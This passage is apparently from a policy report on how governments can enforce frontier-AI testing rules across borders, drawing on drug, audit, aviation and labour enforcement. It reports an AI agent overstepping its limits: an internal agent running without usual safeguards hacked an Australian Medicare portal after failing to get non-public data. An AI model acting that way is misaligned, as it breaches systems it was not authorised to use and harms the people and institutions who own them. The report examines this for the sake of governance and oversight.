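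Companies have delayed or altered AI products for Europe alone. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. After Italy stopped ChatGPT that spring, OpenAI brought it back with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data. Meta's licences for Llama models that process images have excluded companies based in the EU since 2024. Apple held back its AI features on European iPhones until 2025, citing competition law.

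These cases are weak evidence about how developers will test models, because they mostly arose from privacy and competition law and concerned features that a company can switch on or off by country. But they show that large companies are willing to make Europeans wait, which is what a developer would do to keep the cyber-test rule from causing delays elsewhere.

In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that developers will use Europe's reports worldwide only if that is cheaper than preparing a separate set for each country. He proposes a standard summary of each evaluation, covering the model version, the evaluators' access and their methods, so that a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could judge the test without repeating it. He expects this to appeal most to countries that import AI. Countries with their own AI industries may prefer to build their own evaluators, even if that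 costs more.

### The American states and Washington

Europe can't easily reach a model used only in-house, so it depends on the host country to regulate it. In the United States, that regulation has so far come from the states. Virkkunen pointed out to ECO that several of them are already investigating, and California's SB 53 covers internal use.

The federal government has tried to displace these state laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). In December, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws and created a task force to challenge such laws in court. The task force started in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list of laws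 to challenge was still overdue in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft bill that a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed in June. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, large frontier developers would have faced independent audits every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit requirements are much stronger than SB 53's, but the fines would still be far smaller than the gain from an early release in the earlier example.

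The elections of November 2026 made a broad federal ban on state laws much less likely. Democrats won both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that state laws will remain the baseline, because Democrats generally want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. But a strong federal law is also unlikely, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them until January 2029. The executive order and its task force also remain in place after the election, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out, so a court could still strike down a state law.

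Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the June draft's sponsors, is reworking a later bill called the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Foreign regulators would benefit if it passed, because most of that work happens inside the companies.

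Congress can also gather evidence without passing a law. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. The companies could ignore the request in December, but from January House Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia had almost no formal power over AI developers when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites. Its national AI plan of December 2025 had dropped proposals for mandatory rules and relied on existing law. The plan also created an advisory AI Safety Institute with no statutory powers, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported.

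Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not notify anyone in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

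A parliamentary inquiry into AI then called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). An Australian committee can't compel a witness in San Francisco. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon promised immediate notification in future and a review of agent tests going back to November 2025.

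Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. Both companies acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone and said they would welcome a law requiring them to, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

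The committee got more out of OpenAI at the hearing than Australia's legal powers would suggest. The committee's leverage was commercial and political, since both companies want to expand in Australia and need public support for their data centres. But it had to take Kwon's account largely on trust, and no penalty followed. The federal police did not open a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It is also unclear whether the agent's actions broke Australian law.

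In November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from its own review and announced a safety regulator that can impose significant penalties. The government will also consider making it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Legislation is due in 2027. According to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, the standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia and would cover security at all stages of development.

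This plan could reach conduct that the EU's rules largely miss. If a company's access to the Australian market depends on how it controls all its models, the regulator can object to an unreleased one. Making this demand is risky for Australia, because a developer could decide that the market is too small to justify complying. That may be partly why the government also wants companies to train models in Australia, which it believes would give it more "access and influence". Australia would then be a host country, and its inspectors could reach the developers' machines and staff.

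### Customers, public buyers, insurers and investors

A developer's business partners can demand proof of how it works, even though they have no power over foreign companies, because they can refuse to deal with it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks' contracts for technology that supports critical functions to give the bank and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit. A bank that buys an American model directly from its developer for such a function could therefore have inspection rights that the AI Office lacks. But those rights cover the service the bank buys, so they would be hard to extend to an experiment on an unreleased model. If the bank buys the model through a cloud company, its contract may be with that company instead of the developer.

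Other customers can negotiate similar terms. They could require the officer's signed test results before each new version, and a right to cancel if the results turn out to be false. National Law Review advises companies to review the AI-specific promises in their contracts with model providers, and to compare their own audit practices with standards such as ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI. An ISO 42001 certificate shows that a company has a management system, but gives little information about a particular cyber test. A cloud company that hosts a developer's training has more leverage than most customers because it could make computing power conditional on signed logs. But it may also invest in the developer or compete with it, which would give it a reason not to ask for the logs or give the developer a reason to refuse.

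Governments can require process evidence on a larger scale through public procurement. Under a federal memorandum on "unbiased AI", American agencies already ask suppliers of language models for documents such as a model card, which describes a model and its limits. The memorandum is about political neutrality and accuracy, but agencies could require a cyber-test log in the same way. A government can also use its purchases to weaken safeguards. In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering an order that could have restricted companies' efforts to block government uses of their models, according to National Law Review.

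Insurers already ask factories about sprinklers, and they could similarly refuse to cover a developer that can't show when it tested a model. In 2025, however, several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. But that insurance covers agents that businesses deploy, and a catastrophe caused by a frontier model could cost more than any private insurer could pay.

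Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about their safety tests, though it doesn't require them to run any. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its first cases over exaggerated claims about AI, and the two investment advisers involved paid a total of $400,000. A developer that told investors it tested every model before internal use would risk a similar case if its access logs showed that it hadn't. It could avoid that risk by saying nothing about its tests, unless a court found that the silence made its other statements misleading.

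## What cross-border enforcement achieved in other industries

For decades, American regulators have enforced process rules on work done in other countries, usually without the right to enter the premises uninvited. Their record with drug factories, audit firms, airlines and Mexican manufacturers shows what a government can achieve when most of the evidence is abroad.

### Foreign drug factories

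A company that sells medicines in the United States must follow "good manufacturing practice" wherever its factory is. These rules require it to check its equipment, test every batch, investigate failures and keep the original records. Testing finished pills can't replace the rules, because a test destroys the pill and covers only a sample of the batch. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rules by inspecting factories. More than 4,800 factories supply the American market, according to *Drug Safety*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In October 2022, 58% of them, about 2,800, were overseas.

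FDA inspectors see less at foreign factories than at American ones. Their visits to American factories are almost always a surprise, but the agency has given foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice, which GAO warned may let them fix problems first. Inspectors abroad also relied on translators supplied by the factory when they questioned workers. FDA staff based in China and India made some surprise visits, but they took part in only 27% of inspections in China and 10% in India. Claims Journal (2019) reported that workers at some companies had tried to mislead inspectors, and quoted a GAO official's warning that the FDA may never have inspected many of the factories.

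A factory given 12 weeks' notice of an inspection has time to rewrite its logbooks. In January 2014, FDA inspectors arrived at Ranbaxy's factory in Toansa, India, on a Sunday, earlier than the company expected. They found that staff had retested failed materials until the results were acceptable and had not reported the failures. An AI developer could do something similar under the cyber-test rule by privately testing its model with weaker and weaker tools until the model no longer broke into anything.

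The FDA's main penalty is an import alert, which lets officials detain every shipment from a factory without testing it. To detain a shipment, the agency needs only the appearance of a violation. Since 2012, the law has also treated drugs as in violation if their factory delays or refuses an inspection. The FDA can act within days when it has strong evidence. It barred ingredients made at Ranbaxy's Toansa factory from the American market 12 days after an inspection there ended, using a court settlement the company had accepted over earlier violations.

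Surprise inspections probably catch more violations, but the evidence is thin. In *Bottle of Lies* (2019), the journalist Katherine Eban describes an FDA trial of short-notice and surprise inspections in India. The share of inspections that ended in the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60%, and the agency stopped the trial in 2015. The lack of notice may not explain the whole increase, because inspectors may have chosen more suspicious factories or looked harder. The FDA later started a second trial in India and China, and GAO recommended that it build leading practices into its design. The agency was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. In May 2025, the FDA said it would make more surprise inspections abroad.

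The programme has always been short of staff. In October 2025, Sweeney (2025) told a conference of generic drug makers that the FDA had 210 drug investigators, 20 of them in a dedicated foreign group. That group has one investigator for about every 140 foreign factories, although other investigators also travel. During the pandemic, the FDA made only three foreign inspections between March and October 2020 and 18 more by April 2021, according to GMP Compliance's *US Gov. Office asks FDA to improve Foreign Inspection Program*. Inspectors also seem to differ in strictness, as the supply-chain auditors did. In 2024, the chairs of a congressional committee and two of its subcommittees complained of "tremendous variation" in the results of visits to India and China.

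Import bans can also hurt patients, a problem that more inspectors would not solve. If only a few factories make a drug, excluding one of them may cause a shortage. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the FDA had let in at least 150 drugs or ingredients from banned factories since 2013. A manufacturer that knows its product is hard to replace has less reason to fear a ban.

### Chinese audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its standards cover how auditors plan their work, gather evidence and document their conclusions. Its inspectors check compliance by reading the firms' working papers and questioning their staff.

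For years, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. In December 2021, it formally determined that positions taken by the Chinese authorities prevented complete inspections (PCAOB, 2021). The firms could not solve the problem themselves because handing over their audit papers without permission would have broken Chinese law, so fining them would have punished them for obeying their own government.

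In 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that it had invented hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Later that year, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which threatened the audit firms' clients rather than the firms themselves. If the PCAOB could not inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, the company's shares could no longer trade on American markets. At the end of 2022, Congress shortened the period to two years. The threat covered roughly 200 Chinese companies, and the Chinese government, unlike the auditors, had the power to allow inspections.

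The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The board insisted on choosing which audits to inspect without consulting Beijing, reading complete working papers and interviewing anyone involved. Its staff tested these terms in Hong Kong from September to November and concluded that the Chinese authorities had not obstructed them, according to the National Law Review. In December, the board withdrew its 2021 finding. PCAOB (2022) credited the act with giving it the leverage to secure this access. The timing supports that claim, though an agency might be expected to praise a law that strengthened it.

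Vedder Price's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report* points out that the December decision concerned access, not the quality of the audits. The first inspection reports, published in May 2023, covered eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In seven of them, the auditors had signed without enough evidence for their opinion. The board selects audits partly for their risk, so this rate does not describe Chinese auditing as a whole. In November 2023, it fined PwC's firms in China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million after finding that more than 1,000 staff had shared answers to internal training tests. The board would have had little chance of building such a case without access.

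Some evidence also suggests that inspections improve audits. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of American-listed companies in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors with those in countries that did not. Auditors exposed to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but auditors apparently became stricter when inspectors could read their files.

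Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. This probably made it easier for Beijing to sign, because their auditors held some of the most sensitive papers. The threat of delisting therefore gave inspectors access to many audit files but put others out of their reach. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* (2022) notes that the board decides every year whether it still has full access, so Beijing could lose its good standing again, though the board did not reverse its decision in 2023 or 2024.

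### Mexico's aviation authority

Since 1992, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed the government authorities that supervise foreign airlines flying to the United States, rather than trying to inspect every airline itself. It checks whether each authority meets international standards for the process of supervision, such as having an adequate aviation law, enough qualified inspectors, a sound licensing system and a way to make airlines fix faults. FAA assessors mostly see the authority's files and staff, so they cannot directly check whether an airline's mechanics do their work properly.

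An authority that fails gets a "Category 2" rating. The airlines it oversees can keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on those carriers' flights under a shared flight number.

Mexico received this rating on 25 May 2021. Delta had to take its flight numbers off services run by its partner Aeromexico. As travel recovered from the pandemic, American airlines could still add flights to Mexico, but their Mexican competitors could not add flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and reorganised its supervision with technical help from the FAA. The FAA restored the top rating on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade, and Mexican airlines could again apply for new American routes.

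The downgrade got the Mexican government to act, but it was not the first. The FAA had also downgraded Mexico in July 2010 and restored its rating that December, after fixes that did not last. Crashes are too rare to show whether flying became safer after either downgrade.

Because the rating covers a whole country, the penalty falls on airlines regardless of their own safety. Aeromexico could not escape it by proving that its maintenance was excellent. This is unfair to a careful airline, but it gives the airline a reason to demand better supervision from its government. The penalty has little effect when a country's airlines have no American business to lose. Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States a few weeks before the FAA downgraded Thailand in December 2015, and Thailand did not regain the top rating until April 2025.

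### Mexican factories and their unions

For much of the last century, many Mexican workers belonged to unions they had never chosen. An employer would sign a contract with a friendly union, often without the workers' knowledge, and the contract would keep other unions out. In 2019, Mexico reformed its labour law to require personal, free and secret votes on unions and their contracts. The law prescribes how workers choose but does not set the resulting wages.

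The rapid response mechanism, part of the trade agreement in force between the United States, Mexico and Canada since 2020, enforces these rights one workplace at a time. American officials can't see a manager threaten a worker in Guanajuato, so they rely on reports from people who can. *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* (Bown and Claussen 2024) explains that anyone may file a petition or send an anonymous tip. An American committee has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible. If it is, the United States asks Mexico to review the case. Mexico has ten days to agree to the review and 45 days from the request to finish it.

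If the governments disagree, a panel of labour experts can investigate. One panel inspected Orla Mining's Camino Rojo mine in December 2025 and in March 2026 found a severe denial of workers' rights, according to *Labor* (2026), a case tracker run by the trade association ICPA.

The United States can apply pressure before anyone has proved a violation. When it requests a review, it can suspend "liquidation", the step at which customs settles the final duty on a shipment. Goods keep crossing the border, but importers don't know what they will owe. If the violation continues, the United States can remove the factory's tariff preference or charge penalties, and it can block repeat offenders' goods.

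Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026) reports that the United States had opened 51 cases by 28 October 2026, 20 of them since January 2025. The United States opened a 52nd on 2 November against the box maker MadoBox, which denies the allegations, according to The Rio Times' *Mexican Box Maker Blames Layoffs on Avocados* (2026). Most cases end in negotiation. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026) counted six cases that had involved a panel by August. Of the three panels that have reached a decision, two found a denial of rights and one found that it lacked jurisdiction.

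The mechanism has helped some workers a great deal. Workers had gained a new union, a new or revised contract, or both in 11 of the 32 cases that had ended by August 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026). In the car industry, 19 cases had led to eight major contracts covering 21,348 workers, whose pay rose by an average of 8.5% when inflation was 5.5%. American officials estimated in January 2025 that 42,000 workers had benefited, less than 1% of Mexico's manufacturing workforce. Managers elsewhere may also have improved their conduct to avoid a case, but nobody has measured how many did.

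Early cases took between 81 and 132 days from the petition until customs resumed liquidation, according to Brookings' *The track record of the USMCA Rapid Response Mechanism* (2024). Some later cases have taken much longer. In October 2024, a union filed a petition about Akwel, a factory in Ciudad Juárez. Mexico confirmed a denial of rights in January 2025, but the governments didn't close the case until September 2026, 23 months after the petition. The United States asked for panels in three other cases in December 2024, and ICPA had found no public resolution of them by October 2026.

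Results have also weakened. The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025) found that most cases opened since 2023 had not produced a new union or contract. Half of the concluded cases had ended during Mexico's review, and the agreement doesn't make clear whether such a case counts as a first offence when penalties escalate. The group campaigns for a stronger mechanism, but its best example comes from a panel. At Atento Servicios, a call centre, common remedies such as a promise of neutrality and staff training did not bring lasting change. Such remedies may be popular because an enforcer can easily check that a company has published a statement and held a course.

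Pressure can also destroy the jobs it is meant to improve. Maquila Solidarity Network's *What have rapid response labour complaints achieved for Mexican workers?* reports that two of the first dozen factories to face complaints closed. One was VU Manufacturing, which had faced bankruptcy before the first petition and shut down rather than bargain with an independent union.

The 2026 review of the trade agreement left the mechanism's rules unchanged. On 1 July, the United States refused to extend the agreement in its current form until 2042. The agreement will expire in 2036 unless the three countries renew it, and they will review it every year until then. National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* (2026) confirms that the dispute procedures still apply, and the United States opened four new cases between 25 September and 2 November. Negotiations on labour standards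 will probably continue into 2027. The uncertainty gives Mexico, which wants the agreement renewed, a reason to cooperate for now, but it gives factory owners planning for the 2040s less reason to change their labour practices.

### Comparing the four schemes

| | Medicines | Company audits | Aviation | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One factory | Audit firms, through their listed clients | The national regulator, through its airlines | One workplace |
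| Evidence | Factory visits and records | Working papers and interviews | The regulator's laws, files and staff | Workers' petitions, Mexico's review, sometimes a panel's visit |
| Penalty | Detention of shipments | Loss of American share trading | No new routes or shared flight numbers | Unsettled duties, then lost tariff preference or blocked goods |
| Speed | Days after strong evidence, but years can pass between visits | Two years from the act to full access | 4 and 28 months to recover in Mexico's two downgrades | 81 to 132 days in early cases, up to 23 months or more later |
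| Dependence on the host's consent | Needed for visits, not for the ban | Needed for all inspections, not for delisting | Needed for the assessment, not for the downgrade | Built into the treaty, and Mexico investigates first |

In all four schemes, the United States can impose the penalty on its own territory, without needing a Chinese court to collect a fine or Indian police to close a factory. The host country's consent matters for gathering evidence, but a host that refuses can still lose something. The act on audits used this most directly by making refusal of access enough to trigger the penalty, and American drug law now does much the same.

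A penalty also has to affect someone who can fix the problem. A ban on a drug manufacturer's products does this because the manufacturer controls its own records. Chinese auditors did not control access to their records, and inspections began only after Congress threatened companies that mattered to the Chinese government. Similarly, an airline can't hire government inspectors, but it can press its government to hire them.

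Smaller penalties are easier to use. The United States can leave one factory's customs bill unsettled without much harm to itself, and it has opened dozens of cases. Banning an essential drug is much harder, as the FDA's exemptions show. A severe threat can still work without being carried out, as it did with the Chinese auditors, but only if the other side believes it would be.

Insider reports and surprise visits both help reveal practices that records may hide. The labour mechanism would hardly function without workers who report threats and dismissals. At Toansa, inspectors arrived early and probably learned more than they would have from files the factory had three months to prepare. Neither method helps much if the host forbids people to speak or keeps inspectors out.

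These lessons come from a biased sample, because people write more about schemes that lasted and produced cases than about schemes that a host country blocked early. In 2019, the audit inspections in China would have been an example of failure. Changes within a scheme are therefore more informative than its survival. For example, the PCAOB had inspectors and standards long before 2020, but it got full access to audit firms in China only after the delisting threat.

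In 2008, unions complained under an older trade agreement with Central America that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws. Nine years later, a panel rejected the case because the failures had not been shown to affect trade. The newer agreement with Mexico presumes an effect on trade in disputes between governments, and its rapid response mechanism adds deadlines and penalties for individual factories. The first cases under the mechanism took months. However, Mexico was already reforming its labour law, and the US Congress provided $180 million to help, so the new procedure does not account for all of the improvement.

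### How AI differs

Having only a few frontier developers makes each one easier to watch but harder to ban. If a country's hospitals and software companies depend on one developer's model, a regulator that bans it will face the same pressure that produced the FDA's exemptions. The regulator would also have few minor cases to practise on before confronting a company its economy relied on.

The larger difference is that the United States hosts most frontier developers. In all four schemes, it was the enforcer, and the other countries badly wanted to keep using its markets. The labour mechanism suggests how the United States behaves when other countries might inspect its companies. Mexico can challenge an American workplace only if the workplace is already under an enforced order from the American labour board, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Mexico has never brought a case.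 An agreement to let foreign officials inspect laboratories in San Francisco would probably come with similar restrictions.

China's acceptance of foreign audit inspectors is more encouraging, because it shows that a powerful government can yield to a foreign regulator. But China yielded to keep its companies' access to the world's largest capital market, and the inspectors wanted accounting records. An unreleased AI model is more sensitive than those records, and an AI lab that earns little abroad could leave the foreign market, as PetroChina did when it delisted from the New York Stock Exchange.

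AI developers mostly sell services, so customs officers have no shipments to detain. The labour mechanism has the same problem with companies like Atento, because a call centre has no goods on which officials could delay settling duties. The audit and aviation schemes instead limit permission to trade shares or open routes, and a government can similarly limit permission to offer a model. This works only while the developer or a local company controls the service, which may not be the case once a model's weights are published.

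Slow enforcement is a more serious difficulty. A drug factory may make the same pill for ten years, so an inspection in the third year still protects patients. A case as slow as Akwel's would outlast several generations of frontier models, and the developer might have replaced the disputed test long before a ruling. Suspending liquidation avoids some of this delay because it takes effect while the investigation is still open. But a company may then suffer before anyone has shown that it did something wrong, which matters more when the measure stops a model from being sold than when it leaves a customs bill open.

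The aviation scheme copes with change differently, by assessing regulators, whose staff and methods change more slowly than the products they supervise. A foreign government could likewise assess whether the host government checks AI developers' testing well enough, without examining every new model. For American developers, it would first have to find a regulator to assess, because no federal law assigns an agency to supervise how they test their models, and California's SB 53 provides for reports and penalties but not routine inspections.

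## Designing trade measures for frontier AI

A trade measure limits imports, exports or services to press a foreign company or its government to follow a rule. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest proposal for using trade measures to enforce AI rules.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Under the proposal, each country first sets up its own AI regulator. Participating governments then create an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards and certifies the countries that meet them. To be certified, a country must have suitable laws and be able to enforce them reliably.

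In one version, those laws require licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, for companies that do large-scale training, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres may not provide computing power to unlicensed companies, so an undeclared training run would require a data centre to break the law too. The model threshold is a hundredth of SB 53's, though Trager and colleagues expected it to need adjusting.

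Members enforce the standards through trade. They admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain is certified, and they can refuse to sell chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. A country that can't afford its own technical regulator can ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but it still has to impose the penalties itself.

An optional clause would make applying these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments normally prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this clause a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. The clause also makes the system more fragile, because one large market's departure could trigger others and weaken or end the agreement.

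Trager and colleagues cite 2022 research that found treaties enforced through trade or financial penalties were the most likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging, although governments may attach such penalties mainly to treaties they already intend to keep.

Certification makes verification easier because there are few host countries, and their laws, budgets and penalties are mostly public. Assessors also don't need a developer's weights or test transcripts, because the host's own officials examine those and the secrets stay in the country.

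But someone still has to check whether the officer signed before a model got its tools. The host's regulator now does this, and the assessors have to judge whether it would have noticed a breach. If a regulator reports 40 inspections and no breaches, its developers may be honest, its inspectors may be weak, or its government may be protecting a national champion. Assessors could choose a few past cases at random and watch officials compare signature times with access logs. They would learn whether the regulator can check dates, but they would not see what the tests contained, so they could not judge whether it can recognise a poor one.

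The United States is also hard to certify because it has no federal regulator for assessors to examine. California might qualify before the country does, but a system that certifies countries has no obvious way to certify a state.

The import rule has a different weakness, which is that an uncertified model is hard to detect if it was used only to develop a product. A foreign chatbot that runs on such a model is fairly easy to identify, but a car looks the same whether or not its engineers used one to write the braking software. Trager and colleagues would cover AI used in product development, so their rule could eventually apply to most manufactured goods. Members could more reliably apply a narrower rule that covers only models on sale and products that use a model while running.

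### Choosing a target, an instrument and a trigger

Certifying countries is only one possible design. The table gives the main argument for each option and the most likely way it would fail.

| Choice | Argument for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Target:** one company | The penalty falls on whoever broke the rule | Members need evidence about that company's internal work |
| **Target:** one model | Customers can keep using everything else | The developer releases a successor under a new name |
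| **Target:** a whole country | It presses the government that can send inspectors | Careful developers suffer with careless ones |
| **Instrument:** market exclusion | The developer loses sales immediately | Members lose the model too |
| **Instrument:** tariff | Members can raise or lower it gradually | Online services don't pass through customs, and a rich developer may simply pay |
| **Instrument:** chips or cloud computing | It reaches developers with few foreign sales | Few countries control the supply |
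| **Trigger:** proved breach | It is the fairest to the developer | Proof is rare and often comes too late |
| **Trigger:** refused inspection | Members can easily prove a refusal | The developer may be obeying its own government |
| **Trigger:** lack of certification | It works before anything has gone wrong | Everything depends on the certifier's judgement |

Waiting for proof that one company broke a rule and then banning all of its country's models would be slow and unfair. For the cyber-test rule, it would make more sense for members to start by excluding the newest model of a developer that refuses inspectors. If the refusal continued, they could exclude all of the developer's models. They would extend the measure to the whole country only if its government had forbidden the inspection, because the developer couldn't then solve the problem itself.

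Members also have to decide when the measure ends. A developer can wait out a fixed term without changing anything, while a vague condition such as "adequate safeguards" lets members keep asking for more. It is better to end the measure once the developer has corrected the failure that triggered it. An exclusion for refusing inspectors would end when they had completed a visit, and one for a missing test would end when the developer had finished a new 20-day test. The measure could also lapse after six months unless members voted to renew it and published their reasons, so that it didn't continue merely because local competitors wanted it to.

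### How large a coalition needs to be

The deterrence condition from the section on penalties shows how much of a developer's business a coalition must control. If a developer has yearly turnover *R* and earns a share *s* of it in the coalition's countries, six months' exclusion costs it about *s* × *R*/2. With detection probability *d* and a gain *G* from the breach, exclusion deters if

*d* × *s* × *R*/2 > *G*, or *s* > 2*G* / (*d* × *R*)

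For the developer in the earlier example, *R* is $40 billion. The first three gains below also come from that example, and the last is a rough figure for a breach that wins a lasting lead over competitors.

| Gain from the breach | Share needed at 10% detection | At 30% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.31 billion | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| $0.77 billion | 38% | 13% | 6% |
| $1.54 billion | 77% | 26% | 13% |
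| $5 billion | Above 100% | 83% | 42% |

If the EU accounts for a fifth of the developer's sales, excluding all its models from the EU market for six months would cost it $4 billion, more than three times the maximum fine. That would deter the smallest breach even with a 10% chance of detection, but it would deter the $1.54 billion breach only if the chance were above 38%.

The shares in the table apply only if the developer is certain that members will carry out the threat. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will back down, every share doubles. The measure would also be weaker if customers reached the model through a reseller elsewhere, and stronger if customers switched to a competitor and never returned.

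If trade measures are triggered by a refusal to admit inspectors, *d* is close to 100%, because a developer can't hide a refusal. A coalition whose markets supply 8% of the developer's revenue could then outweigh even the $1.54 billion gain. But this trigger only gets the inspectors in, and the chance that they then find and prove a breach may still be 30%.

A laboratory that earns 1% of the same turnover in the coalition would lose $0.2 billion if excluded. This is less than the smallest gain in the table, so exclusion would not deter it even if detection were certain.

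### Chips as a lever

Governments could use access to chips as leverage over a laboratory that sells little abroad. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. American export rules cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so the United States can restrict chips that never enter the country.

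The American government can therefore use this measure against a Chinese laboratory, though China is developing its own chips. A European coalition could hardly use it against a laboratory in California. The Netherlands could stop selling chipmaking machines to Taiwan, but this would take years to reduce the supply of chips and would hurt every chip buyer worldwide.

Even a government that controls the supply of chips needs to know where they go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) reviews checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. One estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is probably no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. The method reveals little about chips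 in transit or in a warehouse. Inspectors can also visit a site, which is expensive, or direct a video tour, which a smuggler could stage or fake with AI.

Exporters can also check the buyer by searching company records for hidden owners before a sale and comparing the buyer's stated purpose with its ordinary business. The ownership search screens buyers only before export, so it would miss later changes in ownership.

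The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces chip controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar doubts that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully solve this, and suggests also relying on exporters and accredited outside auditors. No system for accrediting those auditors exists yet.

A developer could pass all these checks and still ignore the cyber-test rule. Its chips could be in the approved building, under the approved owner, doing the approved kind of work, while its staff gave an untested model access to company code. No one can tell from shipping records whether the developer tested the model before giving it that access.

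Withholding chips is also an imprecise way to correct a poor process. The developer's existing chips keep working, so a ban does nothing about models it has already trained. Later, the shortage affects safe projects along with dangerous ones, and may leave less computing power for safety tests. A long ban gives the target a reason to build its own supply, after which withholding chips no longer puts pressure on it.

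Making each new chip shipment conditional on signed test logs from the previous quarter would be more precise. A developer that keeps expanding its data centres would feel the pressure fairly soon. Cloud companies could act even faster by suspending a single customer, but the largest are American, and some developers own their data centres.

### Rules that leave no trace in the product

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to ban imports of one another's goods and to treat similar goods from different members equally. Trager and colleagues think trade restrictions based on agreed AI standards would probably still be lawful. They assume that trade law covers AI, though they say this is debatable.

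A cyber test may not change the model at all. If two companies released identical models and only one had tested its model before use, a buyer couldn't tell which. In 1991, a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, ruled against an American ban on tuna caught in ways that killed many dolphins, because the fishing method did not affect tuna as a product. GATT members never adopted the ruling, but for years it made bans based on production methods look unlawful.

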